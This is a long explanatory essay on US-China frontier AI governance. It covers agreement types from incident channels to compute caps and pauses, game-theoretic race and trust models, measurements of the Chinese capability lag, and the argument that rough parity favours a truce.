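# Whether rival states can agree on limits for frontier AI, and what rough technological parity changes

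## What an agreement on frontier AI is and what makes one feasible

An international agreement on frontier AI is a commitment by governments to manage or restrain how anyone builds or uses the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from regular talks between officials to a halt on building anything stronger than what already exists. Most begin with the United States and China, which lead the field and host most of the frontier companies. Both governments want the military and economic advantages the technology may bring, so each has reason to fear that holding back its own developers will give the other the lead. Analysts disagree about whether parity, meaning rough equality in capability or resources, makes a deal easier or harder, which is a separate question from whether such rivals can bind themselves at all.

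### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work that produces the next ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which Chinese and foreign contributors prepared for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for model size or training effort. That definition suits a survey of risks, but a treaty needs a threshold that inspectors can apply, which is one reason so many proposals regulate compute instead.

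Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Governments can count chips, unlike ideas, because chips are expensive physical objects that come from a few suppliers.

Export controls are legal limits on selling or renting technology, here advanced AI chips, to a foreign state or its firms. One government imposes them without the other's consent, so they are not agreements, although they may become something to bargain over. In November 2026 the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could obtain under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.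 That month the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts in ways its developers cannot correct or stop, and the harm may reach every state. Official definitions differ in breadth. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which counts only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Two governments that promised to report loss of control to each other would have to make far more reports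 under the European wording.

Many proposals concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that would greatly outperform humans in virtually all economically relevant fields. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so the phrase in an American communiqué may not refer to such a system.

### Kinds of agreement, from least to most demanding

An exchange of views requires only that officials meet and compare assessments. One example is the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping established at their September 2026 summit, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported.

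Under incident notification, each side is also obliged, or at least expected, to warn the other when something goes wrong. The same summit produced a plan for a bilateral channel for such warnings. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. The channel is modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. War on the Rocks (2026) classes both the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding but involve no verification, enforcement or limits on what either country develops.

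Limits on use rule out certain applications of AI without restricting its development. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed more broadly that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so its exact terms are unknown.

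Governments begin to influence how companies build and release their systems when they adopt common safety standards. The World Internet Conference proposes that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that each can compare and review the others' results, and that they jointly check whether developers keep their safety commitments. The proposal excludes military systems, which rivals would find hardest to open to inspection.

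A cap on compute or capability prohibits systems above a certain size or power. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that advocates halting the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-R1 used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

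Such a cap does not stop progress by itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that better algorithms and training data keep making models stronger at a given level of compute. The institute's draft therefore also restricts some research, which brings it close to a pause. A pause is an agreed halt to advancing frontier capability, during which existing systems may stay in use.

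Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, schedules a pause in frontier AI development. As summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, halt frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the halt each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

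Joint development would go further, since rivals would give up separate programmes and build the most advanced systems together. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed in 2023, is one example.

The order is rough. A cap set far above anything that companies plan to train would cost them less than a strict testing standard.

### Four tests of feasibility

People who call an agreement infeasible may mean quite different things by it. Four conditions are worth keeping apart:

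- Each side gains compared with having no agreement.
- Each side can check whether the other complies.
- Each side can answer a breach in time.
- Each government can deliver its part at home.

A government has a self-interested reason to join a deal if it expects a better result for itself than it would get without one. For a pause, the alternative may be an unrestrained race, so a government does not need to care about humanity at large to see a gain. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat self-interest as necessary but not sufficient for feasibility, because practical obstacles such as a lack of verification could still make the deal fail.

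Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, has a technical side and a political one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys technical methods for finding and monitoring AI chips, but concedes that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems "may bind earlier than technical limits". For example, a method that works in a cooperative data centre is of little use if the host government keeps inspectors out.

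The parties must also be able to respond to a violation once they detect it. A breakout is a party's return, secret or open, to development that the agreement restricts. The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which it becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* makes this window the test that Plan A and any similar agreement must pass. Some of the relevant times are short. Finke cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The response must also harm the violator enough to deter it. If the parties cannot shut down each other's chips, Finke expects damage to reputation to be the main reason to comply, but that is a weak deterrent if a violator expects its breakout to make it dominant.

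Even modest agreements can be hard to carry out domestically. Before the United States and China can warn each other of AI incidents, Triolo told VOA, each needs rules that oblige its own companies to report them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A stricter agreement would require leaders to restrain an industry they have promised to promote. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. China's current five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, with AI at its centre.

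The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is strong on verification, at least on paper, but fails on domestic support. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and under the draft governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues believe that these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, though they warn that new training methods could weaken them. Breaches would lead to sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the offending project. Whether governments would gain from the deal is more debatable. Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI capabilities and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They justify this by the risk of human extinction, which many experts put at around 10%, but a government that thinks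 the danger remote would see mostly drawbacks. They also say that the domestic political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

The incident channel, by contrast, requires little of either government and limits nothing, so there is hardly anything to verify or breach. Both governments could announce it within days of meeting, but it would not change the race. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, suggested to a panel that the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

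### Why promises fail and when trust is enough

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, can help explain why two governments might both want restraint and still not get it. Each player picks an action, and a table lists what each player gets from every combination of actions. An equilibrium is a combination in which neither player can do better by changing only their own action. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The theory can be used to identify these stable outcomes, but not to determine which one the friends will reach.

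Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. In the tables below the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher is better. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each side 1, although each would have gotten 2 if both had restrained.

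If the two leaders promise each other restraint, the payoffs in the table stay the same. A still does better by breaking its promise, whether or not it believes B. Sanctions or lost reputation would have to lower a cheat's payoff by more than 1 point to make keeping the promise the better choice. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any realistic commitment between states could do this when survival is at stake.

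If inspection lets B notice A's breakout and resume its own programme at once, A's payoff soon falls from 3 to the 1 of an open race, which is worse than the 2 it gave up. If A's breakout becomes decisive before B can react, A keeps the 3. An agreement can therefore hold even between states that would cheat if they could get away with it, provided each has enough time to respond before the other's breakout becomes decisive.

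In the assurance game, each side prefers joint restraint to a race but restrains itself only if it expects the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman, who call it a trust dilemma, give it these payoffs:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cheating on a partner who keeps the deal now brings 2 instead of 10, so a state gains nothing by it, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a state that restrains alone gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by racing. Which equilibrium the states reach depends on what each believes about the other.

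Sceptics of a moratorium usually reason from the first table, in which America falls behind if it stops and China does not. Katzke and Futerman reply that the usual case for racing assumes a superintelligence powerful enough to overwhelm a nuclear-armed state. Losing control of such a system would threaten the country that built it, and a rival might go to war to prevent its completion. On those assumptions, even a state that cheats successfully is in grave danger, so they choose the second table. Their argument is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to give the winner a large advantage that the loser could survive. Formal race models, such as the one by Roussel and colleagues, produce either situation depending on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be and how much it expects to gain by winning.

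If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint gives A an average of 10*p* in the assurance game, while racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds 1/9, so A needs only about 11% confidence that B will restrain. Katzke and Futerman conclude more generally that verification could be "far from perfect" and still sustain cooperation.

That figure depends heavily on how much worse it is to stop alone than to race together. If the payoff for restraining alone falls from 0 to −10 and the other payoffs stay the same, A needs to be about 58% sure that B will restrain itself. If a race would probably ruin both countries anyway, betrayal adds little harm, so modest trust is enough. A government that thinks it could survive a race but not being left behind will want far stronger proof before it stops.

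## What parity means and how close the United States and China are

A government that fears being left behind will want to know how far apart the two sides are before it agrees to stop. Public estimates in 2026 of the gap between the United States and China ranged from almost nothing to eight months or more, largely because people were comparing different things.

### Five kinds of parity

For frontier AI, at least five kinds of parity matter:

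- Released models: how the best systems that each country's companies have put on sale, or published for download, compare on the same tests.
- Unreleased models: how the systems that developers are still testing, or use only in-house, compare.
- Compute: how many advanced chips each side can use, and how much power it has to run them.
- Military and industrial use: how far armed forces, factories and offices have put AI to work.
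- Capacity to catch up: how quickly the follower could close a gap, given its researchers, money, chips and access to the leader's work.

Two states can be level in one of these and far apart in another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among 2025 models, Grok 4 from the American company xAI scored 147 and Qwen3-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 145, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and Qwen3-Max an estimated 1.5 × 10^25, a ratio of more than 30 to 1. Epoch labels both compute figures speculative, but even if the true ratio were only 10 to 1, xAI would have used far more compute than Alibaba to train a model with a similar score.

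The two countries' use of AI is harder to compare. Armed forces seldom publish what their systems can do, and civilian benchmarks reveal little about those capabilities. In industry, China is ahead in robots and the United States in investment, with $285.9 billion of private money, according to the AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's (2026) story on Stanford University's annual AI Index.

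### How far Chinese models trail

Most measurements cover released models and express the gap as a lag, the time by which the follower's best model trails the leader's. To find the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. At the end of the period, the lag was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet beaten o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025.

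A newer comparison by Epoch AI runs from January 2026 but compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. It is a fair stand-in for a national comparison because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American leaders are closed. The open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in November 2026, gives a direct figure second-hand, citing an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

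The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag in the spring. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine benchmarks in five domains and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American systems only two months old. Some of the scores show how both could seem true:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
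|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber, partly estimated) | 32% | 71% |

On the mathematics test, neither model has much room left to improve, so they look almost equal. To combine the tests, CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points on this scale triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead makes its odds roughly 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90% of the time.

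The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that the private firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap over time where CAISI's chart shows a widening one. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it soon reported a smaller lag for a better Chinese model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model, released in June, as similar to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment made a similar estimate before GLM-5.2 came out. He put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

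In its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then had it attack simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and cautions against drawing conclusions about skills other than cyber.

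Two weeks after CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its overall cyber rating is less reliable than the others because it rests on a single benchmark.

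Nearly all of these estimates put the gap at four to ten months. Whether it is widening or narrowing is much less certain. AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed, CAISI found that the general gap widened up to the spring of 2026, and Artificial Analysis found little change.

### What a lag in months is worth

A lag in months does not tell a government how much more its rival can do. For that, one has to multiply it by the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A seven-month lag is then worth

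14 × 7/12 ≈ 8 points,

which is roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

At 6 points a year, Epoch's figure for models without that kind of reasoning, the same seven-month lag would be a gap of only 3.5 points. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the gap would be about 16 points. The follower would be improving faster than ever and would still reach each level seven months after the leader, so a government that tracked only the lag would not notice that the capability gap had doubled.

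Progress also comes in jumps, which make it less reliable to convert months into points. According to Epoch AI, the open-weight models that trailed by four months in 2026 were 8 points behind on average, whereas four months of steady progress would produce a gap of fewer than 5. One possible reason is a sudden advance by the leader, since a day later the follower would trail by the whole jump in score but by only one day in time.

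Something similar happened in cyber. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 appeared, the American models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen since it began testing. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 and Mythos Preview at 57. Kimi K3 closed part of that gap in July. But the test's most severe result is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. AISI and CAISI found that the best American models achieved this on 20 of 41 tasks on average, and K3 on none. That difference may matter more to a defence ministry than whether the lag is five months or seven.

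### Compute and the capacity to catch up

The gap in compute is wider than the gap in model performance, which is what leaderboards measure. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, describes China in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* as far behind in the volume of advanced chips and memory, and regards this as the binding constraint. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips. But industry uses almost two-thirds of that power, and electricity cannot make up for missing chips.

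The training figures for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max give a rough idea of the scale, but each describes a single run. A company also needs chips for experiments and for serving its users, and a country's total is spread over many companies. Chinese firms have also rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, so a count of chips in China would miss part of what they could use. After Washington tightened the rules on such rentals, Z.ai delayed its releases because it was short of chips, according to a Reuters story cited by Tom's Hardware. If the report is right, compute still constrains Chinese developers, even though the gap with the United States has stayed smaller in models than in chips.

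Opinions differ on how well China could catch up. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. With that many competitors, China would not lose its place if one company failed. Qian's figures on talent are less encouraging for Beijing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Leading Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

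Qian also doubts that China's huge stores of data help much. Labs in both countries start by training models on largely the same internet text, and the later stages of training, which need specialised data, now matter more. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that these stages would take 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

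None of this has stopped China from keeping pace. If its lag behind the United States holds steady while the United States advances, China must be advancing about as fast. The same record is weaker evidence of whether China could do this without American help, or how fast it would close the gap if the United States stopped.

### Why the estimates are blurry

Some of that help may come through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively and deliberately distilling American models, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported. Several of China's leading labs deny that their progress comes from distillation.

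To the extent that Chinese models are distilled from American ones, the measured lag reflects access to American models as well as Chinese developers' own ability. A distilled model can also be uneven, strong where the copied outputs included many examples and weak elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason for K3's poor results on cyber exploits. If American companies cut off access to their models' outputs, the lag could grow without any change in the quality of Chinese research. Tom's Hardware speculates that it might reach nine months.

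Unpublished models are a separate problem, because a release date only shows when a developer let others use a system. Suppose an American company holds a finished model back for three months of safety tests, while a Chinese company publishes its equivalent as soon as it is ready. If the American model still comes out seven months before the Chinese one, the American company had the capability ten months earlier. A model can also be withdrawn after release for political reasons. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching off access for everyone. A ranking limited to publicly available models would then have left out a leading American model that still existed.

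Developers also tune their models to the tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard across a remarkable number of labs, not just Chinese ones, and says many buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. Tveit Ihle found that Chinese models' lag nearly doubles on private tests, which suggests that tuning inflates their scores more than those of American models. He thinks Chinese developers may be doing this unintentionally. Private tests are therefore the better guide, but there are fewer of them, and outsiders cannot check the questions.

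Some errors can make China look further behind than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, and it believes it slightly underestimated them.

### What each side believes

Perceived parity is what each government believes about the gap, and much of what officials read about it comes from headline percentages. The AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3%. That figure came from one benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. Within days,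 the Chinese state newspaper China Daily presented the 3% as the lowest gap on record in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

Percentages of this kind depend heavily on the test. By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28% below the best American model's 65. The firm had recently changed its method, and American companies had released stronger models. Rankings are just as unstable. In July Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the best American models on a test of front-end coding. K3 was third in the Artificial Analysis ranking that month and ninth by mid-September.

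Americans who accept that China is behind may still feel unsafe. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Korea Times that the gap was "narrow and fragile". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took K3 as proof that the United States must not slow development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the fear is more psychological than technical. People treat Chinese plans as achievements and China's power stations as usable compute, so another month of measured lead does little to reassure them. That explains why alarm has persisted through a year of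 tests showing China behind, but it gives too little weight to the uncertainty about unpublished models and the direction of the trend.

Chinese opinion has moved quickly too. Hindustan Times reports that early in 2026, developers in China were pessimistic about overtaking American models before 2030. After GLM-5.2 appeared in June, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long". Musk's forecast doesn't require the gap to narrow, since a country that stays seven months behind would match June's frontier around January.

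Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, holds that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. The measurements show that China is behind, but there is little public evidence that its leaders believe they can catch up. Tang's confidence fits McGuire's claim, but the founder of a listed company has reasons to sound confident, and his colleagues' pessimism a few months earlier does not fit it at all. If McGuire is right, Beijing would see a freeze at present levels as giving up a contest it still expects to win, while many in Washington already think the US lead is too small to risk.

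## The argument that parity favours a deal

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model in January 2025. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that if China had really caught up, both countries had more reason than before to call a truce. Many Americans had instead concluded from the release that their country had to race harder.

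They were not sure that it had. DeepSeek's model matched OpenAI's second-best system while a stronger one, o3, was on the way, and OpenAI claimed that r1 was a distilled copy of its own work. So their argument is conditional, and runs roughly as follows:

- Whoever first builds AI that is smarter than humans will dominate the other side, perhaps forever, and the loser faces subjection or destruction.
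- When the two sides are nearly level, either could win.
- Both are averse to the risk of losing.
- They could instead agree to a truce that keeps the present balance of power.

The case for a truce therefore gets stronger as the race gets closer. The argument rests only on national self-interest, so it applies even if neither government cares about the other or about humanity.

Goldstein and Salib illustrate this argument with a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner with half a mile to go may sensibly race an opponent who has all ten miles left. If both start level and can agree to call the race off, they should, because both then keep what they have and neither is shot.

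### The odds at which a state prefers a truce

Goldstein and Salib make this argument in terms of expected value and risk aversion but give no figures. Suppose, for illustration, that the two states are competing for 100 units of wealth and power. The winner takes all 100, while a truce gives each state 50.

A risk-neutral state cares only about the average number of units it can expect. A risk-averse state values each extra unit less than the last. A simple way to represent this is to value the units at the square root of their number, so that 100 units are worth 10, 50 are worth about 7.1, and 0 are worth 0.

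| | Race at 95% odds of winning | Race at 50% odds | Truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral state | 95 | 50 | 50 |
| Risk-averse state | 9.5 | 5 | 7.1 |

With a 95% chance of winning the race, both a risk-neutral state and a risk-averse one would rather race than accept a truce. At 50%, the risk-neutral state is indifferent and the risk-averse state clearly prefers the truce. The risk-averse state starts to prefer the truce when its chance of winning falls below about 71%.

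Parity helps because both states must accept a deal, and near parity neither is confident enough of winning to refuse. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning and the follower 5%, the follower would accept an equal split but the leader would refuse. Two risk-averse states both accept only when each has between a 29% and a 71% chance of winning. If both are risk-neutral, their chances must be exactly equal.

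The argument depends on each government's own estimate of its chances of winning. If both put their chances at 75%, both will refuse a deal, even though they cannot both be right. Near parity in models also does not guarantee even odds if one side has many times the compute.

### Momentum

Goldstein and Salib accept that AI may differ from a footrace, where a narrow win is worth as much as a wide one. In their example, a state whose AI is 5% better than its rival's might gain an extra 5% of world output, while one whose AI is 10% better might gain 20%. They say such races have momentum, meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. This could happen if AI speeds up economic growth and the proceeds fund still better AI.

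Both of their figures fit a formula in which the gain is one-fifth of the square of the lead. Going from a tie to a 1% lead is then worth 0.2 points of world output, while going from 10% to 11% is worth 4.2 points, or 21 times as much. A state that is well ahead has good reason to press on, but level rivals are on what Goldstein and Salib call "the flattest part of the utility curve". Their first investments gain them very little, and the other side can cancel that gain by matching them.

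This argument is persuasive if a state gets the value of its lead straight away, but much less so if a small lead grows by itself. Suppose that better models speed up research so much that a 1% lead doubles every three months. After a year the lead is 16%, which is worth 51 points under the same formula. The initial 1% was worth only 0.2 points on the day, but it grew into the much more valuable lead, so rivals would have a strong reason to race when they are tied. Close rivals also race harder in some formal race models.

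The argument that a rival can match each investment holds only if the rival notices in time and has the chips to respond. The United States could probably match a Chinese sprint, but China might not be able to match an American one because it is short of advanced chips.

China's lag has stayed within a range of several months since 2023, which is some evidence against the idea that the American lead compounds. But people still did most AI research during those years, so the trend may be a poor guide to a period when AI systems do it.

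### Whether winning is decisive

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the first premise most thoroughly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Advocates of racing expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough for "complete world domination".

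Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state might need AI at level 30 to overpower a rival at level 15, whereas advocates of racing assume that at some point a lead of one level is enough. A 15-level lead is hard to get. The leader may see diminishing returns from more compute and data, while followers can learn from its models by distilling them. Followers can also steal a model. AI companies generally score two or three on a five-point security scale, and only a five would keep out a determined, well-resourced state. A follower that fails to steal a model can still turn to sabotage or missile strikes.

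Military power also depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories may not be able to build as fast as software improves. The leader could still pull away in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such speed makes loss of control more likely, in which case no state would hold the advantage. They do not consider any of these points conclusive.

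If they are right, the case for racing gets weaker, but so does Goldstein and Salib's case for a truce, because fear of losing is a strong reason to sign only if the loser would lose nearly everything. Suppose the winner ends up with 60 units and the loser with 40, instead of 100 and nothing. At even odds, the risk-averse state in the earlier example would give up only about half a unit of its 50 to avoid the gamble, compared with 25 if the winner took everything.

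Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use their doubts to revise the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. They start with 3 each for joint restraint, 2 each for a race, 4 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because winning might not bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

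That is true only in a strict sense. If the rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's better argument is that a state's choice can affect its rival's. Racing gives the rival a reason to race too, while a state that holds back can use deterrence or offers of cooperation to influence the rival.

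Governments' belief in an AI advantage can cause trouble even if the advantage never arrives. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think American dominance through AI may be technically impossible, but warn that adversaries who fear it may take extreme preventive action. They suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast that great powers would attack data centres, first with cyber weapons and perhaps then with missiles, to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence alone. A leader with a 95% chance of winning an undisturbed race may have much worse odds once the follower can attack, so even a confident leader has some reason to want parity.

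### Whether governments fear losing

Goldstein and Salib assume that governments fear being dominated more than they want to dominate others. Many scholars of international relations would agree. Defensive realism, one of the field's main theories, holds that states seek survival and security above all.

Political leaders often talk differently. The United States has declared that it wants "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in MacCarthy, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, 2026). Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Politicians have reasons to talk this way in public whatever they privately fear, so these statements are weak evidence of how much risk they would accept.

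A deeper objection is that the present balance may not suit both sides. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, attributes the technological contest to incompatible aims for the world order and accuses China of wanting to revise the existing one. Beijing also objects to the status quo, accusing Washington of holding back Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". Unlike the runners in the footrace, who are content to go home with what they had, a government may not be content with its current position if it thinks the existing order is unfair to it or expects that position to weaken over time.

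Fear of losing can also be a reason to race, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which the United States considers equally bad. If it cares only about its own survival, it will build, because building carries the lower risk. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

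The third premise therefore gives little support for a deal without the fourth. A government terrified of losing will accept a truce if it finds one credible, and will race otherwise.

### Whether a truce is on offer

The runners in the footrace can cancel their race, but Goldstein and Salib do not want the two countries to give up advanced AI, so a truce would be more complicated than the analogy suggests. Their follow-up essay, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter". A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or health care, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up medical discoveries and economic growth.

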